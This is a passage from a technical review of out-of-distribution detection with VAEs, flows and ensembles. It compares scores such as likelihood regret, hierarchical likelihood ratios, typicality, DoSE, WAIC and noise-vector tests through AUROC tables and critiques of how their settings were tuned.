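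Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* that collapse nevertheless seriously limits detection. They change the training to connect the image more strongly to its latent variables at several levels. Their score, the adaptive likelihood ratio, selectively combines information from several layers instead of relying on a single boundary between upper and lower layers.

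Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, keep the score of Havtorn and colleagues and change the sizes of the layers. They fix the total number of latent dimensions b and the number of layers N, and make each layer smaller than the one below it by the same ratio r. The size of layer i, counted from the bottom, is

l_i = b · (1 − r) r^(i−1) / (1 − r^N)

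With b = 32, N = 3 and r = 0.5, the formula gives layers of about 18, 9 and 5 dimensions. A small r leaves the top layer with almost no dimensions, while an r close to 1 makes the layers nearly equal. Williamson and colleagues expect the top layer to lose the content of the image if it is too small and to store irrelevant detail if it is too large.

They trained a model for each r of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared these with five control layouts, such as layers that grow towards the top or have a narrow middle. The best layouts were:

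| Training dataset | Best ratio r | Layer sizes, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.75 | 14, 10, 8 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 18, 9, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 170, 43, 11 |

For each training dataset, the same ratio was best for all the foreign datasets in the main comparison, except in one metric on SVHN. These layouts also beat those of Havtorn and colleagues, who used 8, 16, 8 for grey-scale images and 128, 64, 32 for colour images. On easier foreign datasets, the choice of ratio mattered little.

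Williamson and colleagues also estimated how much information the top layer held about the image. The estimate was low for r = 0.1, where detection was worst. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising as r increased well beyond 0.25, the best value, so more information in the top layer did not mean better detection.

The study supports the view that layer sizes affect the score, but it gives no way to choose them without foreign data. Williamson and colleagues picked each ratio by its results on the foreign test sets, and the best ratio was different for each of the three training datasets. They also prove that an optimal ratio exists, but this adds little because only finitely many whole-number layouts fit a fixed budget, so one of them must be the best.

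The size of the latent space may not have been as constant as it seems, either. In the grey-scale model of Havtorn and colleagues, the bottom layer's 8 dimensions are channels on a 14 by 14 grid, which makes 1,568 latent variables. The upper layers have only 16 and 8. If Williamson and colleagues kept that design, raising the bottom layer from 8 to 14 channels added 1,176 variables, while the upper layers lost only 6. Part of the improvement could then come from a larger model.

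### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues compared all three scores with plain likelihood in their 2024 study of Resultant. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs.

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Hierarchical ratio | Adaptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.249 | 0.855 | 0.891 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.077 | 0.349 | 0.523 | 0.867 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.235 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
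| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.580 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.677 | 0.452 | 0.525 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.642 | 0.347 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.630 | 0.360 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.805 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.671 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.693 | 0.735 |

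On the two classic pairs, regret scores 0.855 and 0.967, reasonably close to the original results of 0.875 and 0.988. But it fails with a VAE trained on CIFAR-100, where it ranks most house numbers as more familiar than photographs, contrary to the claim that regret has no failure case. The same VAE design does well after training on the similar CIFAR-10, so the difference is hard to predict from the datasets. The failure is consistent with the cancellation formula. Regret compares encoder errors, and an encoder trained on a hundred varied classes may have smaller avoidable errors on smooth house numbers than on new photographs.

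Both hierarchical scores do much worse than likelihood when the model was trained on SVHN, and the adaptive ratio even reverses the ranking that likelihood gets almost perfectly right. The adaptive ratio is the best of the three on the classic colour pair, so it would look excellent in a comparison limited to pairs on which likelihood fails. Li and colleagues argue from such results that new scores should at least match likelihood on every pair, and note that the hierarchical ratio's formula does not guarantee this.

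Some of these figures differ from the original ones. Havtorn and colleagues measured 0.939 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, not 0.642, and 0.999 on MNIST against FashionMNIST, not 0.805. A different k could explain part of the gap, since in the original experiments the looser bound alone scored 0.988 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 with k = 1 but 0.746 with k = 2. But the entries of 0.891 and 0.984 for the hierarchical ratio match figures in Havtorn and colleagues' main results, so Li and colleagues may have copied them instead of rerunning the experiments.

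### Foreign inputs that both scores can miss

Neither score can detect a deviation that affects the two bounds equally. In the earlier linear example, the decoder can produce only points on the diagonal of a plane. If it has Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the point (100, −100), which is far off the diagonal, has a tiny likelihood and an enormous reconstruction error. But the relative likelihoods of different latent values are the same for this point as for the origin, so the posterior is also the same. An encoder that is exact at the origin is therefore exact here too, and the regret is zero.

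The hierarchical ratio can also miss damage that lowers both bounds equally. Suppose a clean photograph has an ELBO of −100 nats and a looser bound of −150, and a damaged copy has −900 and −950. Both images score 50, although the damage lowered the ELBO by 800 nats. The ratio rises only when the encoder's information about the lower layers improves the explanation of the image, and that information doesn't help if the decoder cannot reproduce the damage at all.

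Havtorn and colleagues warn that their scores assume out-of-distribution inputs differ in high-level features, and would likely fail if the inputs differed only in low-level statistics. Examples of such low-level changes would be grain from a failing camera sensor, slight blur or compression artefacts. They suggest that a complementary bound, which takes the lower layers from the encoder and the upper ones from the prior, might detect these changes, but they did not test it. Their test datasets also include no noise or constant images.

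Likelihood regret does reassuringly well on uniform noise, with AUROCs of 0.994 and above. Unlike the encoder in the linear example, a real encoder does not ignore what the decoder cannot reproduce, and strong noise evidently disturbs its output. However, uniform noise is an extreme case, and weaker noise may leave the encoder's output almost unchanged.

The hierarchical ratio can also miss an image whose top-level code is unusual, because the terms that compare the top layer with its prior appear in both bounds and largely cancel. If the upper layers encode an out-of-distribution image far from all the training codes but still predict its details well, the ratio stays low, just as reconstruction error stays low for a distant point on the diagonal.

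## Do several statistics or several models work better than one likelihood?

Likelihood regret and the hierarchical ratio each reduce an image to the difference between two log-likelihood estimates, so anything that shifts both estimates equally cancels out. Other methods are meant to lose less information. Some check whether the likelihood is unusually high or low, or look at its terms one by one. Others compare the likelihoods from several models, or test the latent vector instead.

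### The typicality test

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

T = | −(1/M) [ log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_M) ] − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. With M = 1, the test judges a single input. It requires no second model and no change to the VAE, but the estimate of the entropy matters. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating it from images that the model generated. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test then flagged none of the NotMNIST batches of 25 images, whereas it flagged all of them when Ĥ came from the training images.

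They draw 50 random batches of size M from held-out in-distribution images and set the threshold at the score that 99% of these batches fall below.

The test gains power from batches because averages vary less than single scores. Suppose −log p(x) follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 nats for both datasets, and the foreign average is 100 nats lower. For single inputs, a threshold with 1% false alarms lies 258 nats from the average and detects only about 6% of the foreign images. For batches of 25, the standard deviation falls to 20 nats and the threshold to 52, so the test detects 99% of the foreign batches.

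The results for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST follow this pattern:

| Batch size | FashionMNIST batches flagged | MNIST batches flagged | NotMNIST batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 99% |
| 10 | 4% | 94% | 100% |
| 25 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The false alarm rate is above the intended 1%, perhaps because 50 random batches are too few to locate a 99% threshold precisely.

No batch size helps if the out-of-distribution images have the same average likelihood as the training images. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the two averages are nearly equal for NotMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of the 25-image NotMNIST batches.

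Nalisnick and colleagues reported single-input results only for Glow, but two later studies tested single inputs on VAEs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.901 for the test on FashionMNIST against MNIST, lower than the 0.931 for plain likelihood on the same VAEs. These VAEs did not have the usual reversal, so the result doesn't show whether the test can correct it.

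*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) reports much worse results with three kinds of Bayesian VAE, described below. The single-input typicality score had an AUROC between 0.405 and 0.564 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, around 0.64 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and around 0.44 for the reverse pair.

The typicality test can have an AUROC below 0.5 because foreign likelihoods can lie closer to the training average than most in-distribution likelihoods. Suppose four in-distribution images have −log p(x) of 80, 90, 110 and 120, and the training average is 100. Their typicality scores, which are their distances from that average, are 20, 10, 10 and 20. Foreign images at 98, 101 and 103 score 2, 1 and 3, so the ranking is completely reversed. The test works well when foreign likelihoods lie far outside the normal range, but badly when the training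 images themselves have a wide range of likelihoods.

### When unusual terms cancel

An image can have a typical likelihood even when its reconstruction and KL terms are both unusual. Suppose that, across a VAE's training images, the reconstruction term averages −80 nats with a standard deviation of 5, and the KL term averages 20 nats with a standard deviation of 4.

| Input | Reconstruction term | KL term | ELBO |
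|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training image | −80 | 20 | −100 |
| Foreign image | −60 | 40 | −100 |

The two images have the same ELBO, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate them. Reconstruction error alone would rank the foreign image as more familiar, because the decoder reconstructs it better. But the foreign image's reconstruction term is 4 standard deviations from its training average, and its KL term is 5 standard deviations from its own. Adding the squares gives a score of 4² + 5² = 41 for the foreign image and 0 for the typical one, so this score separates them.

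Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, argue that such cancellation explains much of the failure of VAE likelihoods. The decoder may reconstruct an out-of-distribution image well because the image shares textures with the training data, even though its code is improbable under the prior. Alternatively, the reconstruction may be poor but the code unusually probable. In either case, the favorable term can offset the unfavorable one in the ELBO. Their histograms for CIFAR-10 against SVHN support this, since the length of the code and the reconstruction error each separate the datasets more clearly than the ELBO does.

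### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues compute several statistics for each image and measure how common their values were among the training images. They named the method density of states estimation (DoSE) after a quantity in physics that counts how many states of a system share a given value, such as an energy. For VAEs they use five statistics:

- the cross-entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior, which is the average of −log p(z) over latent vectors from the encoder;
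- the entropy of the encoder's distribution;
- the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior;
- the average reconstruction log-likelihood;
- the importance-weighted estimate of the log-likelihood, with 16 samples.

The first version of DoSE fits a kernel density estimate to each statistic. This places a small Gaussian bump on the value of every training image and averages the bumps, giving a smooth curve that is high wherever training values were common. The score adds up the negative logarithms of the five densities:

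S(x) = −[ log q₁(T₁(x)) + … + log q₅(T₅(x)) ]

A density estimate can also detect unusual values in the middle of a range. If a statistic was always close to 10 or 20 on the training images, a value of 15 gets a low density, although it may equal the average and so look normal in a typicality test.

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the statistics are independent, and these are not. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so the sum counts some of the evidence more than once. The second version of DoSE avoids assuming independence by fitting a one-class support vector machine to all five values together. This classifier learns a boundary around most of the training points without any out-of-distribution examples.

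Morningstar and colleagues compared both versions with other scores on the same VAEs:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, kernel density | DoSE, one-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| MNIST against Omniglot | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST against mirrored MNIST | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |
| MNIST against upside-down MNIST | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.830 |
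| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| FashionMNIST against Omniglot | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST against uniform noise | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST against mirrored FashionMNIST | 0.658 | 0.599 | 0.658 | 0.625 |
| FashionMNIST against upside-down FashionMNIST | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.748 | 0.728 |

DoSE is nearly perfect on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but likelihood already did well there, so the improvement says little about how DoSE would handle a VAE with a reversed ranking. On flipped digits, plain likelihood does slightly better. (No method could reach 1 on mirrored images, because a mirrored 0 or 8 is still a valid digit and a mirrored T-shirt is still a T-shirt.)

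On colour images, Morningstar and colleagues tested Glow rather than VAEs. With Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent vector and the log-determinant of the Jacobian. For a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.404 for likelihood, 0.634 for typicality, and 0.861 and 0.949 for the two versions of DoSE. The likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 images overlapped, but the two sets separated when the log-density and log-determinant, which add up to the log-likelihood, were plotted against each other.

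DoSE works on an already trained model, but the user has to choose the statistics, the density estimator and its settings. Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound that should indicate which statistic to use, but several statistics had nearly the same bound, so they kept them all. They report that adding uninformative statistics does little harm. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) applies a related idea to probabilistic circuits, another family of generative models, though its test works on batches rather than single inputs.

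### The likelihood path method

Huang and colleagues follow the same two-stage procedure as DoSE but use fewer statistics, which they derive from a general principle. A VAE computes its likelihood from the means and standard deviations that its encoder and decoder output. Huang and colleagues call this chain of numbers the likelihood path. They argue that it contains all the relevant information, which the final likelihood mixes together.

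The full vectors are too long for a simple density estimate, so the method keeps three lengths:

- u(x) = ‖x − x̂‖, the reconstruction error;
- v(x) = ‖μ(x)‖, the length of the encoder's mean;
- w(x) = ‖σ(x)‖, the length of the vector of the encoder's standard deviations.

The second stage fits an outlier detector to these three numbers on the training images. Huang and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance and COPOD, a detector based on how far each value lies in the tails of the training distribution. They also tried taking u from a VAE with only one or two latent dimensions, and v and w from another with about 1,000. A very small latent space makes it hard to reconstruct out-of-distribution images accurately, while a large one leaves more room for their codes to lie apart from the training codes.

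Their main theorem gives conditions under which a foreign image must have either an unusual code or a poor reconstruction. It assumes that foreign and in-distribution images are at least a distance m apart, after setting aside a small share of each. The largest reconstruction error e on in-distribution images must be less than m/2. The theorem also requires either that a constant K limits how far apart two images can be when the encoder gives them nearby codes, or that the decoder's output changes by at most L times the change in the code, with L no larger than K.

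If a foreign image has almost the same code as a training image, a smooth decoder must return almost the same picture for both. That picture resembles the training image, so it is a poor copy of the foreign one. When L = K and the encoder's condition has no additional slack, the theorem guarantees that the codes differ by at least m/K or that the foreign image's reconstruction error is at least m/2 − e.

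With m = 10, e = 2 and K = 5, either the codes differ by at least 2 or the error is at least 3, which is larger than any in-distribution error. With m = 5 and e = 2, the assumptions still hold, but the theorem only guarantees an error of at least 0.5. Many in-distribution images may have larger errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are hard to determine for a real network.

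The theorem is also about distances between codes, while the method measures only their lengths. Huang and colleagues justify this by observing that the training codes lie close to a sphere, and they modify the training objective to bring them closer to it. But two codes of length 10 are 14.1 apart if they point in perpendicular directions, so a foreign code can be far from every training code and still have a normal v.

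The experiments used the VAE architecture of Xiao and colleagues:

| Dataset pair | ELBO | One VAE, COPOD | Two VAEs, COPOD | One VAE, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 against upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
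| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST against upside-down FashionMNIST | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likelihood path method's AUROC of 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 against SVHN and the reverse pair is higher than that of any VAE score in the earlier sections, including likelihood regret, which reached 0.875 and 0.924. It is also far higher than the 0.279 that Xiao and colleagues measured on the first pair for the weighted sum of reconstruction error and latent distance, although both methods use similar information. One likely reason is that a small reconstruction error always lowers the weighted sum, whereas in the likelihood path method an error well below the usual range is a sign that the input may be out-of-distribution. The modified training may also have contributed.

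Huang and colleagues compared their small VAEs with the published DoSE results, which come from Glow for the colour images, and did not run DoSE on their own models. Their results therefore don't show whether three statistics work better than five. They also don't cover constant images, noise, or CelebA and LSUN, which were the hardest foreign datasets for the VAE of Xiao and colleagues.

### Ensembles and WAIC

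Several models trained on the same data should agree about familiar images, but nothing forces them to agree about others. Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed in 2018 to use this disagreement through the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_i(x) − variance of log p_i(x)

WAIC takes the mean and the variance over the models i in the ensemble, and a low WAIC marks an image as OOD. An OOD image with a high average likelihood can still get a low WAIC if its likelihood varies enough between the models.

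The two terms in WAIC have different units, so their balance depends on the unit chosen for the likelihood, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a mean log-likelihood of −8,800 nats with a standard deviation of 10 between models, and a house number has a mean of −7,760 with a standard deviation of 40. Their WAIC values are −8,900 and −9,360, which correctly makes the house number look less like the training data than the photograph. In bits per dimension, the means are −4.13 and −3.64 and both variances are below 0.001, so the ranking reverses.

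Morningstar and colleagues computed WAIC with five VAEs. Compared with likelihood, it raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.950 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.893 on Omniglot and from 0.998 to 0.878 on uniform noise. Apparently the five models' likelihoods did not vary much more on noise than on images of clothes. WAIC therefore did worse on the inputs that likelihood detects most reliably, and it required training five models. Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the original WAIC results on Glow.

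### Bayesian VAEs

A Bayesian VAE replaces a single set of network weights with a distribution over all the weights that fit the training data reasonably well. Sampling from this distribution gives an ensemble without training each member from scratch. Glazunov and Zarras did this for the decoder and compared three methods:

- Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, in much the same way as a VAE's encoder does for every latent coordinate.
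- Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and uses noisy gradients to guide it through the well-fitting region, collecting samples on the way.
- Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) runs ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through in the later stages.

Glazunov and Zarras sampled 200 decoders from each model and computed several scores from the 200 likelihoods of each image. One of them, the disagreement score, comes from earlier work. It turns the likelihoods into weights w_i that add up to 1 and computes 1/(w₁² + … + w_N²). The result is N if all N decoders give the image the same likelihood and close to 1 if one likelihood is much larger than the rest, so a low value marks the image as out-of-distribution. Glazunov and Zarras added two scores, the entropy of the same weights and the standard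 deviation of the log-likelihoods.

The table gives the AUROCs with SGHMC:

| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | MNIST against FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.404 | 0.604 | 0.571 | 0.999 |
| WAIC | 0.558 | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.999 |
| Disagreement | 0.953 | 0.804 | 0.853 | 0.973 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.973 | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.985 |
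| Standard deviation of log-likelihoods | 0.996 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.999 |

Averaging the likelihoods of 200 models does not fix the reversal on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but the spread of likelihoods across the models is informative on all four dataset pairs. WAIC includes this spread, but Glazunov and Zarras explain that the variation in average likelihood from image to image outweighs the differences between models.

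The standard deviation probably beats the disagreement score because it does not saturate. Suppose three models give one image log-likelihoods of −100, −120 and −140, and another image −100, −200 and −300. One model has practically all the weight in both cases, so the disagreement score is about 1 for both images, while the standard deviations are 20 and 100. Like likelihood regret, the standard deviation is unaffected by anything that shifts all of an image's log-likelihoods equally, such as the brightness bias of the decoder distribution.

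The result depends heavily on how one samples the models. These are the AUROCs of the standard deviation for each method:

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | MNIST against FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backpropagation | 0.996 | 0.900 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| SGHMC | 0.996 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| SWAG | 0.199 | 0.713 | 0.593 | 0.804 |

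With SWAG, the models disagree more about clothes than about digits, even though they were trained on clothes. WAIC has the same AUROC of 0.199 on this pair, which suggests that the variance was large enough to outweigh the mean. Models that fit the training data well do not necessarily disagree about out-of-distribution images, and users cannot tell from the training data which sampling method will produce useful disagreement.

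SWAG adds the least training time of the three methods, almost none. Bayes by Backpropagation took up to five times as long to train as an ordinary VAE, and SGHMC took somewhat less time than that. Both are still faster than training more than five separate models. Scoring takes a lot of computation with all three methods, because each image needs a likelihood estimate from every sampled decoder, and each estimate may require many latent samples.

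Glazunov and Zarras tested both directions of each pair, which rules out a score that simply favours complex images. But they designed their scores after seeing how the existing ones performed, and tested them on the same four pairs. Their VAEs are also unusual, because the average likelihood reaches only 0.571 to 0.590 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where other studies report 0.98 or more. The scores may behave differently on a more typical VAE.

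### Testing the noise vector

A flow turns each image into a vector that should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian, so one can test whether it does without computing a likelihood. An early test compares the vector's length with √d, the typical length in d dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, this test flagged no MNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch.

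Length is a weak check because even a vector of ones passes it. Signal in the Noise (Bomatter and colleagues) instead treats the coordinates of one vector as a large sample. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,072 numbers, which should be independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image provides enough data for a statistical test.

The method uses two tests. The first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the sorted coordinates with the values expected from a standard Gaussian, and would reject a vector of ones. The second looks for dependence between coordinates through the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the vector oscillates at each frequency. For independent Gaussian numbers, the standard deviation of the spectrum divided by its mean should be about 1, and regular patterns raise this ratio. The second test catches vectors that pass the first. For example,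 a Gaussian sample sorted from lowest to highest still has the right distribution of values, but its smooth upward trend concentrates the spectrum at low frequencies.

To combine the tests, the method calculates the share of held-out in-distribution images with a lower value on each statistic. It uses the larger share as the score, so an image counts as out-of-distribution if it fails either test. With two statistics, up to 10% of in-distribution images can score above 0.95, so the threshold must be calibrated on the combined score, which again requires only in-distribution images.

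Bomatter and colleagues ran the method on continuous normalizing flows, which transform noise into an image by following a learned differential equation and can run the same equation backwards. They also computed typicality and the kernel density version of DoSE on these flows:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
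| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The noise test has the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, typicality and DoSE score below chance, and even the noise test reaches only 0.671. In the CIFAR-10 against SVHN test, the images with the highest typicality scores were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which have unusually high likelihoods for that dataset.

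Bomatter and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, to CIFAR-10 images. The noise test averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was much better than DoSE at detecting JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65), but worse on Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00) and reduced contrast (0.60 against 0.70).

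The method's main weakness is handling large areas of constant colour. The flow does not turn these areas into proper Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the method flags some in-distribution images as out-of-distribution.

The experiments don't include a VAE version of the method, and adapting it would take more than replacing the flow with an encoder. A VAE's code often has only about 100 coordinates, so a single image provides far less data for the tests than it does with a flow. The encoder's means are not standard Gaussian even for training images, because coordinates that the VAE doesn't use have means close to zero. The power spectrum also depends on the order of the coordinates, which follows the pixel grid in a flow but is arbitrary in an ordinary VAE's latent vector. Finally, the tests can't detect foreign detail that the encoder discards, because the code doesn't contain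 it.

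## How can one tell whether a score is reliable across model families?

The noise test of Bomatter and colleagues has results only for flows, and likelihood regret has detailed results only for VAEs. Other scores work with any model that provides a likelihood. An AUROC depends on the model, the settings and the out-of-distribution images tested as well as on the score, but papers often quote it as if it depended on the score alone.

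### One score on several models

The table lists AUROCs for three scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The background ratio compares a model with a second one trained on corrupted images, input complexity corrects for compressed file length, and WAIC penalizes disagreement within an ensemble. The figures from Ren, Serrà, Choi and their colleagues are as reported in the comparison by Havtorn and colleagues.

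| Score | Model | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | PixelCNN | 0.930 | Ren and colleagues |
| Background ratio | VAE | 0.298 | Li and colleagues |
| Background ratio | VAE | 0.265 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Background ratio | Glow | 0.064 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| Input complexity | Glow | 0.950 | Serrà and colleagues |
| Input complexity | PixelCNN++ | 0.929 | Serrà and colleagues |
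| Input complexity (PNG) | VAE | 0.912 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Input complexity | Hierarchical VAE | 0.833 | Havtorn and colleagues |
| Input complexity (PNG) | VAE | 0.757 | Li and colleagues |
| WAIC, five models | Glow | 1.000 | Choi and colleagues |
| WAIC, five models | VAE | 0.943 | Li and colleagues |
| WAIC, five models | PixelCNN | 0.628 | Ren and colleagues |
| WAIC, five models | Glow | 0.143 | Morningstar and colleagues |

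The largest disagreement about WAIC is between two ensembles of the same model family. Choi and colleagues reported a perfect result on Glow, while Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.143, barely above the 0.064 of plain likelihood. (Their text gives 0.06 instead.) Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original result. Different log-likelihood units, which affect WAIC's ranking, might explain part of the gap. For input complexity, the results for the two ordinary VAEs differ by 0.155, more than those for Glow and the hierarchical VAE.

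The background ratio seems to depend on the family, because two groups independently found that it fails on VAEs. The result on Glow is harder to interpret, because for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC is within 0.001 of plain likelihood's on all eight foreign datasets that Morningstar and colleagues tried. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood apparently left the ranking almost unchanged, which would happen if that log-likelihood hardly varied between images or varied in proportion to the main model's. The 0.064 may therefore reflect an unsuitable background model rather than a general weakness of the ratio on flows.

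To isolate the effect of the model family, one would have to change only the model. Morningstar and colleagues computed all their scores on the same trained models, so the scores are comparable. But they used VAEs for grey-scale images and Glow for colour images, so no dataset pair has results from both families. Studies also differ in how they prepare the images. Havtorn and colleagues trained their FashionMNIST model on binarized images, in which every pixel is randomly set to black or white according to its grey value, while Xiao and colleagues kept all 256 grey levels.

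Xiao and colleagues tested one score, input complexity, on two model families. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.518 with Glow, close to the 0.524 they found with a VAE and PNG. On MNIST against FashionMNIST, it reached only 0.633 with Glow. In these experiments, failure was associated with the score rather than the model family, although Li and colleagues measured 0.993 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 with their own VAE.

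Some scores must be modified before they can be used with another model family. Likelihood regret, for example, re-optimizes an encoder, and a flow or a PixelCNN doesn't have one. According to the published reviews of Xiao and colleagues' paper, a first attempt on other families during the review period adjusted only the last layer of the network for each image. The reviewer who had asked for the experiment found it somewhat rushed.

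The same reviewer pointed out that someone who can choose the model needs to know which combination of model and score detects the most out-of-distribution inputs. Testing every score on a VAE doesn't show this, because a score that fails on a VAE may work very well on the model it was designed for. A comparison on VAEs mainly helps people who already have a VAE and want to add a detector.

### Settings chosen with foreign data

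Ren and colleagues tuned the background ratio's corruption rate on one out-of-distribution dataset, NotMNIST letters, and ran the final test on another, MNIST digits. This is more careful than tuning on the test set, but the letters are similar to the digits. A rate that works for written characters may not work for photographs.

Xiao and colleagues measured 0.924 for the ratio on a VAE with FashionMNIST against MNIST, using the best of three corruption rates. Morningstar and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.15, the middle of the range in which Ren and colleagues had reported success, and measured 0.503. Their ratio also failed on VAEs trained on MNIST, with 0.404 for clothes and 0.277 for uniform noise, whereas Xiao and colleagues write that every method works nearly perfectly after training on MNIST. The networks also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the corruption rate, but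 a user clearly shouldn't expect 0.924 from every reasonable setting.

The hierarchical likelihood ratio has a less visible choice, the number k of lower layers to draw from the prior. For each OOD dataset, Havtorn and colleagues report the k with the highest AUROC on that dataset. With their FashionMNIST model, this was k = 2 for Omniglot characters but k = 1 for the same characters with inverted grey scale. Someone using the detector would not know which of the two to expect, so they could not choose k this way. Havtorn and colleagues nevertheless list the hierarchical ratio among methods that make no assumptions about OOD data, and the background ratio among those that use prior knowledge of it.

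Suppose k = 1 gives AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.60 on two foreign datasets, and k = 2 gives 0.60 and 0.95. Choosing k separately for each dataset gives 0.95 on both, but using the same k for both gives an average of 0.775.

Havtorn and colleagues also describe a rule that requires no foreign data. It computes the ratio for every k and flags an input if any ratio differs significantly from those of in-distribution images. The rule is sensible, but the AUROCs in the paper don't measure its performance, and testing several values of k raises the false alarm rate. BIVA has ten layers, so k can take nine values. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The actual rate would probably be lower because the nine ratios are related. One can control it by using held-out in-distribution images to set a threshold on the largest deviation.

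Recent studies still tune on the same data they report results on. Williamson and colleagues (2025) did this with their layer sizes, and Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) did it with their tabular detectors. But Kim and colleagues treated all 14 methods alike, which makes their comparison fairer.

### How much do reported numbers vary?

Even plain likelihood, which has no settings beyond the number of samples, gives very different results on FashionMNIST against MNIST:

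| Study | Model | AUROC of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, ROC curve | VAE | 0.165 |
| Xiao and colleagues, table | VAE | 0.201 |
| Li and colleagues | VAE | 0.235 |
| Havtorn and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.268 |
| Glazunov and Zarras | Bayesian VAE (SGHMC) | 0.404 |
| Huang and colleagues | VAE | 0.87 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | VAE | 0.931 |

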